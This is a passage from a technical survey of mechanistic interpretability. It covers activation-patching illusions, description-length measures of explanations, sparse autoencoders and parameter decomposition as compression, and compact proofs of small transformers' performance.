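Now let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, and patch the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). Their difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds for every base and source, even though this direction doesn't carry x to the output on ordinary runs. The patch takes x from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and changes the output through h₂, which is normally inactive. A researcher would wrongly conclude from the swap that the direction carries x to the output.

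Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the patch. They also argued, as did Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues, that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the original paper and Wu and colleagues' reply.

The three-neuron network is evidence for both sides, because they are answering different questions. Patching the mixed direction does control the output, so it passes any test of control, but it gives the wrong account of how the network normally produces that output. Two checks reveal the error. The first compares the patched activations with those on ordinary runs, where h₂ never takes the value 2 that the patch gives it. The second replaces both h₁ and h₂ with their averages, which leaves the output unchanged, so neither neuron is necessary.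 The first check would miss the error in the layer with the finished total and the leftover z, because the patched activations there, 12 and 3, are exactly those of an ordinary input such as (4, 5, 3). The second would catch it, because replacing the leftover neuron with its average doesn't change the output, as it would if the network still had to add z.

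## Measuring how far an explanation compresses the model

An explanation can pass most of the tests so far by leaving nothing out. The whole network is trivially a faithful and complete circuit, and it also passes every swap test when treated as an algorithm with one variable per neuron. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron-by-neuron account of a network as perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. The minimality test discourages unnecessary parts, but it ignores how complicated each remaining part is. Description length measures both the size of an explanation and the size of its errors in bits.

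### A code in two parts

Suppose someone wants to send a model's outputs to a colleague who has the list of prompts but not the model. One way is to send a table of the outputs. Another is to send an explanation that predicts them, followed by corrections. The second message has length

L(explanation) + L(behaviour given explanation).

The minimum description length principle is to prefer the explanation that makes this sum smallest.

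For example, take 1,000 prompts with eight equally likely outputs. Each output takes 3 bits, so the table takes 3,000. Now take a rule that needs 200 bits to state and predicts the output correctly on 95% of the prompts. The colleague has to know where it fails. If the failures follow no pattern, this takes

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits per prompt,

or 286 bits in total. On each of the 50 failures, the right output is one of the seven that the rule did not predict, which takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, or 140 in total. The whole message is about 627 bits, roughly a fifth of the table's length. Here is how it compares with some alternatives:

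| Explanation | Stating it | Where it fails | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of outputs | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Rule that is right on 95% | 200 | 286 | 140 | 627 |
| Rule that is right on 99% | 400 | 81 | 28 | 509 |
| Rule that is always right | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Rule that is right on 12.5% | 200 | 544 | 2,456 | 3,200 |

The 99% rule and its corrections take the fewest bits in total. Getting the last ten prompts right would add 200 bits to the rule but remove only 109 bits of corrections. The rule in the last row does no better than guessing, so its corrections take as many bits as the table.

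An explanation can also assign probabilities to outputs. Encoding an output with probability p then takes log₂(1/p) bits, so confident mistakes add many bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) writes the two-part code in this form, as L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) for a model H and data x. If the 95% rule gives 95% to the output it predicts and divides the rest equally among the other seven, each success takes 0.07 bits and each failure 7.13. The total is again 427 bits on top of the 200 for the rule. Surprise accounting also adds the bits for the explanation to the bits for the outputs given the explanation, when the explanation is an estimate of the model's behaviour.

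Compression also depends on the number of prompts. The 95% rule takes 200 bits plus 0.43 bits per prompt, while the table takes 3 bits per prompt, so the rule is shorter only when there are at least 78 prompts. An explanation of a single output can't compress that output, so its length is justified only if it also covers other inputs or describes what happens inside the network.

### The answer depends on the language

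The 95% rule's length of 200 bits depends on the language used to state it. Switching languages can change a rule's length by up to a constant, which may easily exceed the difference between two explanations. In the table, the rule that is always right has a total of 600 bits, and the 95% rule has a total of 627. If another language had a built-in operation that shortened the 95% rule to 150 bits and left the other rule's length unchanged, the 95% rule would have the lower total, at 577 bits.

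More data solves this problem only if the explanations differ in accuracy. On 10,000 prompts, correcting the 95% rule's errors takes about 4,270 bits, so the 50 bits saved by its shorter statement no longer matter. But the line of Python for addition modulo 113 and Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric algorithm predict equally well, so a code for the outputs can separate them only by the length of their statements. The Python is shorter because the language has a built-in operator for remainders, but it doesn't describe the network's own steps.

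Researchers who fix the description language before comparing explanations at least can't pick a language that favours the explanation they prefer. Repeating the comparison in a second language shows whether the ranking depends on the first.

Researchers also cannot tell how close they are to the shortest explanation, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Finzi and colleagues describe a stronger limit, which Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. Every formal system has a length L such that it cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, even though nearly all strings do. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. We can therefore prove that a network has a short explanation by producing one, but cannot prove that a large network has none. Some researchers measure the length of a proof instead.

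### Separating structure from noise

The total length does not show how much there was to explain. If somebody had chosen the 1,000 outputs by rolling an eight-sided die, the shortest description would be about 3,000 bits long, and it would contain no explanation. A measure called sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, counts only the structure. In the simple version that Finzi and colleagues give, the sophistication of a string x is the smallest K(S) among sets S for which

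K(x | S) > log₂ |S| − c.

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, |S| is the number of strings in S, and c is a small allowance. The condition means that, once we know S, hardly any description of x is shorter than its position in a list of S's members. So x is a typical member of S, and S captures every regularity in x. The die rolls are a typical member of the set of all lists of 1,000 outputs. A very short program describes that set, so the rolls' sophistication is close to zero.

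In the worked example, S could be the set of all lists that differ from the 95% rule on exactly 50 prompts. Describing S takes little more than the 200 bits for the rule, and the corrections identify one list in S. But this separates structure from noise only if the failures have no pattern. If all 50 involve names that the model splits into two tokens, we can describe where the rule fails in a short sentence and save most of the 286 bits. The list is then not typical of S, and the rule leaves out part of the structure. Trying to compress an explanation's errors is therefore a good way to check whether the explanation is complete.

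Sophistication places no limit on how long the programs may run, so a trained network can contain hardly any information by this measure. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of a game and the training algorithm are both short, so a short program can produce AlphaZero's weights by repeating its training, provided that it also fixes the random choices. That program describes the weights exactly, but it does not explain how the network chooses a move.

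Finzi and colleagues respond by limiting the observer's computation. They take the program P that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

among programs that run within a time limit T. The length of that program, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can find in the data X. The other term measures what still looks random to that observer. A secure pseudorandom generator, for instance, turns a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. Its output therefore has almost no epiplexity, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and they estimate it by training neural networks. A limit on running time is also only a rough stand-in for what a person can follow.

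### Compressing the activations

A mechanistic explanation has to compress something inside the network, and not only its outputs. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, start with the activations. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activation vectors within a fixed tolerance for error. The sender transmits the active features and their strengths, and the receiver uses a decoder to rebuild the vector. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

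L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Researchers usually train these autoencoders to make L₀ small because they assume sparse descriptions are easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues object that a larger dictionary typically allows a smaller L₀ for the same error. If we care only about sparsity, the best dictionary is a lookup table, with a separate feature for every input and exactly one active at a time. The formula penalises this dictionary because picking one feature out of a huge number takes many bits.

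They illustrate this with layer 8 of GPT-2, at 7 bits for each strength:

| What the sender transmits | Active features | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Features of a published autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for each possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row because they multiply 7 by the 1,999 bits needed to pick out the feature, but their formula adds the two numbers. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, although the comparison slightly favors it because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two capture all of it.

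However, the text itself is a much shorter message than any of these. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits, and anybody who has GPT-2 can recompute every activation exactly from the text. This is a version of the zip-file objection. The message is short because the receiver computes the activations with GPT-2, which is the network we wanted to understand.

The objection seems to threaten any account that equates understanding with compression. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) avoids it by requiring that a person both have a compact representation of something and be able to use it to generate the information they need. Someone who memorised every bit of a zip file would have the compact representation but could not answer a simple question about the contents. This requirement seems right, but it makes understanding depend on the person as well as on the number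 of bits. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) adds that understanding involves grasping how things fit together, and models the content of understanding as a graph that one can compress.

Ayonrinde and colleagues require explanations to be independently additive, meaning that the explanation of several active features together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one. Otherwise, a reader would have to consider combinations of features, and even 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs. A zip file fails this condition because changing one bit can garble everything after it, so a single bit has no meaning of its own. An ordinary sparse autoencoder satisfies it for the activation vector, which it reconstructs by adding up one vector per feature. The features' effects on the output may still not add up, because later layers are non-linear.

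Ayonrinde and colleagues tested whether shorter codes give better features by training autoencoders of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and comparing those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

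Description length can also counter feature splitting, a common fault in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into many narrow ones. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary with just A and B has 0.2 active features on average. Splitting them into "A only", "B only" and "both" lowers the average to 0.19, and splitting like this always improves sparsity. But if we send each feature's presence or absence separately, the first dictionary takes 0.938 bits per input and the split one takes 0.954. If A and B nearly always occur together, say on 9% of inputs, the split dictionary takes only 0.598 bits, which justifies a feature for "both".

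This preference arises only because we send the features one at a time. A code for the whole combination of features would take the same number of bits with either dictionary, because both describe the same four cases. Independent additivity is a reason to send the features separately, since a reader is supposed to understand them one at a time as well. Ayonrinde and colleagues depart from this for hierarchies such as "animal" and "bird", where sending "bird" only after "animal" takes fewer bits, even though more features are then active on average.

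In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether a feature should be a single direction. Their autoencoders use blocks of several directions, so that a block's activation indicates both that a concept is present and which variety of it. They could not choose the block size by reconstruction quality, because it improved whenever they enlarged the dictionary, the blocks or the number of active blocks. They therefore counted the bits needed to encode which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. To decide how much error to allow, they degraded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 until its performance on other tasks suffered. Classification tolerated the loss of a fifth of the variance, while depth estimation tolerated less.

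Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which directions are active. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 30 directions individually out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. But larger blocks also require sending more coordinates. On DINOv3, blocks with two to four dimensions gave the shortest codes, and even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three. On artificial data with known factors, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each factor's variance, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The artificial data had the structure that blocks assume, so this result shows only that the method works when its assumption is true.

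The choice of code can change which parts an explanation has. Cammarata and colleagues described the curve detectors in InceptionV1 as separate neurons for curves at different orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds to curves at every orientation, and the position within the block gives the orientation. On this account, the network has one curve feature, and each separate detector captures part of it.

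### Compressing the weights used on each input

A short code for activations describes what a network has computed at some layer, but not how it computed it. Braun and colleagues therefore decompose the weights, using a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the network's entire list of weights as a sum of components, each of which may span several layers. The method aims for each input to need only a few components, so that one could delete the others for that input without changing the output.

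They measure a component's complexity by its rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r of these. If there are C components, the ideal description length for an input is

the sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank),

where log₂ C is the cost of naming a component and α is the cost of giving a strength for each rank-one piece. This formula determines when to merge two pieces. Suppose log₂ C is 10 and α is 8. On an input that uses both pieces, sending them separately takes 36 bits, while sending them as one component of rank two takes 26. On an input that uses only one, the separate piece takes 18 bits, but the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore pays if more than 8/18, or 44%, of the inputs that use either piece use both. A larger α produces finer components, while α = 0 merges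 everything back into the original network.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its computations over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors in all three, but it required a lot of compute, was sensitive to its settings, and relied on gradients to estimate which components mattered.

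A more basic problem is that the formula counts the bits needed to name components but not the bits needed to describe them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. For every training input, one can invent a simple component that gives the right output on that input by itself, then add one more component to make the total equal the network's weights. Each input now needs only one component, and the outputs are perfect, but nobody had to look inside the network to construct the decomposition. Like the dictionary with one feature per text, it is a lookup table. A full two-part code would also count the bits needed to describe every component.

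Bushnaq and colleagues rule out such cases with a stricter test, which requires the output to stay the same when we delete any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly. The lookup table fails this test because restoring the components for other inputs disrupts the answer. The test also identifies parts that cancel, which the completeness test missed. In the earlier example, D and E both count as important because removing either one alone changes the score.

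Nobody can test every combination of components, so stochastic parameter decomposition, a 2025 method, tried random ones. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into rank-one pieces. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and each token position needed 205 of them on average. Identifying those 205 takes around 1,440 bits, so even a sparse explanation of one prediction is long.

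The pieces reproduce the model only partly. The table gives the loss on new text, and how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss:

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

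Restricting each prediction to the pieces it supposedly needs gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. The worst combinations of the other pieces do far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40, so the claim that the other pieces are unneeded is false for some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues would not require perfect robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from parts that do almost nothing, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

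There is better evidence that the pieces are meaningful. Most respond to coherent categories of text, and editing a single piece by hand changed how the model predicts emoticons. The new method also needed fewer active parts for the same loss than transcoders, which replace a layer's MLP with a sparse set of readable features, when each method used its usual training objective. That advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although the new method did better on tests it had not been trained on.

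Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. Suppose two mechanisms operate on different inputs but write to the same output direction u, one reading direction v and the other w. Their matrices sum to uvᵀ + uwᵀ = u(v + w)ᵀ, which still has rank one, so a penalty on rank doesn't favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues discourage such merging with an extra penalty on pieces needed for many inputs, but they suspect that rank may fail in other ways they haven't found.

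They also concede that even the right measure for weights would be "merely a proxy measure". They want a short description of the computation, including what happens when the pieces interact through the network's non-linear functions. Two sets of weights can take the same number of bits to describe even if the weights in one set act separately and those in the other interact in complicated ways. Nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

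### Compressing the function

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to say in general what such a description should look like. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, together with the function that each box computes. The diagram may follow the network's layers, or it may divide the computation differently. They then apply the two-part code to the model's function:

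L(function) = L(explanation) + L(function given explanation).

They call the first term complexity and use the second to measure faithfulness. With ordinary data, adding the two makes sense because some of the errors are noise that no model should fit. A network has no such noise, because we have its exact weights. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a threshold for faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it. This rules out very short explanations that make serious errors, but the user must choose the threshold. In the table of rules, a 95% accuracy threshold would select the 200-bit rule, even though the 99% rule has the smaller total.

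Their central condition is that two ways of explaining a part must agree. One is to label each box in the diagram directly, according to its place in the structure. The other is to work out what function the box computes and then describe that function. A diagram commutes when both routes lead to the same result. The condition fails if someone labels a box "detects colour" because of where it sits, but its function has nothing to do with colour.

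Agreement alone would allow every box to be labeled "a mathematical function", which is true but useless. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε. If every reconstruction is exact, putting the boxes together recovers the whole model. With a tolerance, small errors can grow as they pass through later boxes. If each of ten boxes in sequence doubles the error it receives and adds an error of ε, the final error is 1,023ε. A tolerance for each box is not enough without some limit on how much later boxes amplify its errors.

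To measure complexity, they add the bits needed for the diagram, the bits for the function in each box, and the bits for translating those functions into human terms. They call the first two together representation complexity and the third interpretation complexity. The sum is an upper bound on the length of the explanation. They illustrate representation complexity with a linear classifier that uses 64 numbers to identify one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits and each box or wire takes 16:

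| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared step that feeds the animal and colour parts | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same step feeding only the animal part | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| Separate matrices for animal and colour | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

Gauderis and colleagues stop at the third row, where cutting an unnecessary wire has separated animals from colours. Because the classifier is linear, we can also multiply the two matrices in the animal part together to get the fourth row. It computes the same function with far fewer bits, but it omits an intermediate step that the network takes. Some of the methods that Gauderis and colleagues classify have to preserve only the overall function, and for those the fourth row is the better description. It is not acceptable for methods that have to preserve each part's function.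 Compression therefore favours explanatory faithfulness only if the threshold covers the intermediate steps as well as the output.

The ranking also depends on how we count. If each weight took 1 bit instead of 8, the single matrix would need 304 bits and the third description 344. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, its length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity. They warn that these measures can rank explanations differently. In the table, for example, the single matrix has the fewest boxes but the most bits. Their criterion for explanations that are hard to vary subtracts complexity from the logarithm of accuracy, so it also depends on which measure is used.

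None of these figures includes interpretation complexity, the cost of putting the functions into human terms. This is where the zip-file objection enters the framework. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a concise description need not be easy to interpret, for instance if it replaces parts that match human concepts with fewer but stranger ones. Their parsimony criterion says that a new description improves on an old one if and only if

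the fall in representation complexity ≥ the rise in interpretation complexity.

This rule follows from adding the two quantities. It is sensible, but applying it requires assigning a number to interpretation complexity, which depends on what the reader already knows.

They get around this by assuming that whenever the code gives one description fewer bits than another, the shorter one is also at least as easy to interpret. Any compression then satisfies the criterion, because the right-hand side is never positive. Such a code would give short codewords to the kinds of description that people tend to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. The motivation is explanatory optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. Gauderis and colleagues stress that their theorems do not depend on the conjecture.

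That is true, but the guarantee that compression helps interpretation then adds little, because it assumes that the code already ranks descriptions by how easy they are to interpret. Nobody has shown that a particular code does this, and Gauderis and colleagues say that the one in their classifier example does not. Researchers could test whether a code comes close by giving people descriptions of different lengths and checking how well the people predict what the network does.

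## Proving a model's performance from an explanation

Suppose we have a network's weights and want to prove that it always outputs the largest of several numbers. Without an explanation, we have to run the network on every possible input, but if we know how it works, we may be able to check far fewer cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this reduction to measure how good an explanation is.

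This still measures compression, but of the calculation that establishes the network's performance. Jason Gross, who led the study, explains the difference in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). A sparse replacement with more weights than the original network can still shorten the calculation if it leaves less to compute for each input.

### The verifier, its bound and its cost

Let s(M) be the average score of a model M over a stated distribution of inputs, for instance its accuracy. The aim is to prove that

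s(M) ≥ b

for some number b. The proof has two parts. The first is a verifier, a program V that reads the model's weights and returns b = V(M). The second is a mathematical argument that V(M′) ≤ s(M′) for every possible setting M′ of the weights. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues take the number of arithmetic operations in V as the length of the proof. They measure tightness by b/s(M), which is 1 when the bound is exact. Only the cost of checking the proof counts. Months spent studying the network add nothing to its length.

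Two proofs of a model's accuracy need no explanation of how the model works. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input and gives its exact accuracy. The empty proof uses no compute and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. If the model is always right, running it on half of the inputs guarantees at least 50%, so plotting guaranteed accuracy against compute gives a straight line between these two proofs. An explanation is useful if it gives a bound above this line. The best bounds available for each amount of compute form a frontier, and a better explanation should raise it.

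Because the argument holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The method replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that hurt the model's performance most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. For the model that output a + b − c instead of a + b + c, the hypothesis that only a mattered got a perfect score from causal scrubbing. With the worst replacements for b and c, the hypothesis guarantees only that the mean squared error is at most 10, which isn't useful because shuffling the outputs gives an error of 6. Using the whole network as its own explanation doesn't help either, because it leads back to the brute-force proof.

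### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of K numbers from 0 to 63, with K = 4 in the main experiments. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and gives its answer at the last position. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. Four numbers give 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and Gross told Filan that running a model on all of them takes about a minute and a half. Running it on every possible input of 20 numbers would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

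The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are all 45, the 50 gets over 99% of the attention, but if the others are all 49, it gets only 53%. Attending to a number usually raises that number's own logit the most. This fails for some numbers below about 7, which matters little because only one sequence in 7,000 has all four numbers that low. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the attention head have almost no effect.

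The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Roughly, a mixture of two distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worse of them alone. To prove that the model is right on (12, 50, 7, 23), it is therefore enough to check simpler sequences such as (12, 50, 12, 23) and (7, 50, 7, 23), which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are only 87,360 ways to choose these three numbers, though the proof must also account for how often each one appears. The count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. There would be about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers, but still only 87,360 such choices. In the interview, Gross says this step requires just one insight, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

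Proofs that need less computation also avoid checking every triple. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so they can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one case and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. Some proofs also simplify the matrix that determines attention. In a typical model, this matrix is nearly rank one, with its largest component about 620 times as large as the next. These proofs compute the largest component exactly and bound the rest.

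How the proof combines these bounds strongly affects how tight the result is. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0. If we bound the parts separately, their minimums are 0 and −10, which gives a lower bound of −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. But if we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can add its average for each y to the first part before taking the minimum, which makes the bound exact in this example. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. They use another trick to bound what is left of a matrix after removing its main piece.

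They tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 proofs that need less computation, made by combining ten options for one step, five for another and two for a third. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models. The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, their term for the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were right.

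| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention matrix, with a cruder bound on the rest | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points, which is strong evidence that understanding a model can shorten a proof. The next step is much less impressive, since it takes 16 times fewer operations but loses another 25 points. Overall, proofs that leave fewer dimensions unexplained are shorter. The relationship is weak among the shortest proofs, and simplifying the attention matrix leaves fewer dimensions unexplained without saving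 any operations on a model this small.

Gross and colleagues also tested their claim that, for proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. They measured faithfulness by the ratio of the attention matrix's largest piece to its second largest, because the one-direction account leaves less out when this ratio is higher. Models with higher ratios did get tighter bounds, which supports the claim, but the effect is modest. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, raising the ratio from 500 to 700 raises the predicted b/s(M) by about four percentage points, and the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models.

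### Small errors with no pattern

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small pieces of the attention matrix that look random and seem to do nothing useful. An ablation would show that they don't matter on average. When the researchers deleted the part of attention that depends on position, for example, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof has to establish that such parts can't do harm on any of the inputs it covers.

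Suppose we add 10,000 numbers, each of which is either 0.01 or −0.01 with no pattern. The total will usually be around 1 in size, but if we know only the size of each number, we have to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with the attention matrix, which is a product of several matrices. They approximated each matrix separately to avoid multiplying them out, so they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. Looseness multiplies across steps, so if each of three steps makes a bound 100 times too loose, the final bound is a million times too loose. Their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee on accuracy worthless.

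It may be impossible to explain briefly why such errors stay small. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular set generally requires checking every pair. Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A full proof would have to cover the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, which is difficult because some poisons kill in tiny doses. In the interview, he says that nearly all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms, and very little into the part that contains the explanation.

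### A network that adds up rectangles

The transformers in the 2024 study had no MLPs, and non-linear functions are the hardest part of a network to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines the MLP in networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric account of modular addition describes the MLP's input and output, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a variant called the pizza algorithm, in which the MLP doubles the frequency of its input waves, but they confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every input.

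Yip and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons in the MLP works mainly at one frequency k. The neuron shifts its input wave by an angle φ and its output wave by almost exactly 2φ. The neurons for each frequency have angles spread around the circle. If there were infinitely many of them, adding up their outputs would give the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

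taken over a full circle. Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by 0, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles, as students do in calculus. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose width comes from the weights and whose height is the value of the curve at that neuron's angle.

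This account makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without running it on any inputs. The bound covers the non-linear part of ReLU, for which the curve's slope is at most 2. This limits how quickly the curve can move away from the top of a rectangle, and adding up the largest possible gaps gives a bound that holds for all values of a, b and c. The number of operations needed to compute the bound grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers.

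In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bounds on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across frequencies, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. They count any bound below 1 as meaningful, but the naive bound they report, 0.85, is a fairer comparison. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks, 100 of which had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total. The actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of these frequencies, and the median bound for that 82% was 0.40.

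The bound is loose because it adds up the errors of all the rectangles, whereas in the network an overestimate in one place partly cancels an underestimate next to it. Nobody has found a way to show how much cancels that takes little computation. Gross told Filan that when he gets stuck trying to shorten a proof, he usually finds something about the network that he hasn't understood. Here the researchers know which angles the network uses but not why those angles approximate the integral so well. The proof helped them find this gap, which testing the outputs alone would not have revealed.

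The pizza algorithm multiplies the logits by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so it can hardly distinguish the answers when this factor is close to 0. The networks' actual logits don't have this weakness. Yip and colleagues found that this is because most neurons also respond slightly to a second frequency, twice the first, which adds a term that favours the right answer when the main term is small.

The result bounds only the error of the integral approximation, not the accuracy of the whole network, so it is narrower than the guarantees for networks that find the largest number. Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the approach to networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

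### Building a proof from a crosscoder

In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The decoder for layer l reconstructs that layer's activations as Dₗu, where u is the vector of feature strengths on an input. If the final reconstruction is close to both the right answer and what the model computes, the model must perform well.

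The first of these distances is easy to calculate. To bound the second, the proof works through the layers in order. Let εₗ be a bound on the gap between the real activations at layer l and the reconstruction, and let fₗ be the function that the layer computes. Then we can take

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a gap between two inputs. The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers. The second is the new error, which is how far the layer's output on one reconstruction lies from the next reconstruction.

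Calculating the new error separately for every input would mean running every layer on every input, which is what the proof is supposed to avoid. The researchers therefore compare the layer's output with a sum of contributions from single features:

‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Dₗu‖.

Each gᵥ depends on the strength of only one feature, so it can be computed once and reused for every input. The first term on the right is the error from interactions between features, and it would be zero if the features never affected each other's contributions.

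For each neuron in an MLP, the researchers pick the feature with the largest effect and treat the others as error. Suppose a neuron receives 5 from one feature, 1 from a second and −1 from a third. The dominant feature supplies 5/7, or 71%, of the total absolute input. The interaction measure is again a worst-case count, now at each neuron, so it includes 2 units of possible error here even though the two smaller inputs cancel and the neuron behaves exactly as if only the dominant feature were present.

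The researchers tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's input. They obtained a non-vacuous bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, because the errors from interactions are already large and each layer can amplify the error it receives, as in Gauderis and colleagues' chain of boxes. The proof is also incomplete because the researchers have not yet worked out the corresponding terms for attention and layer normalisation.

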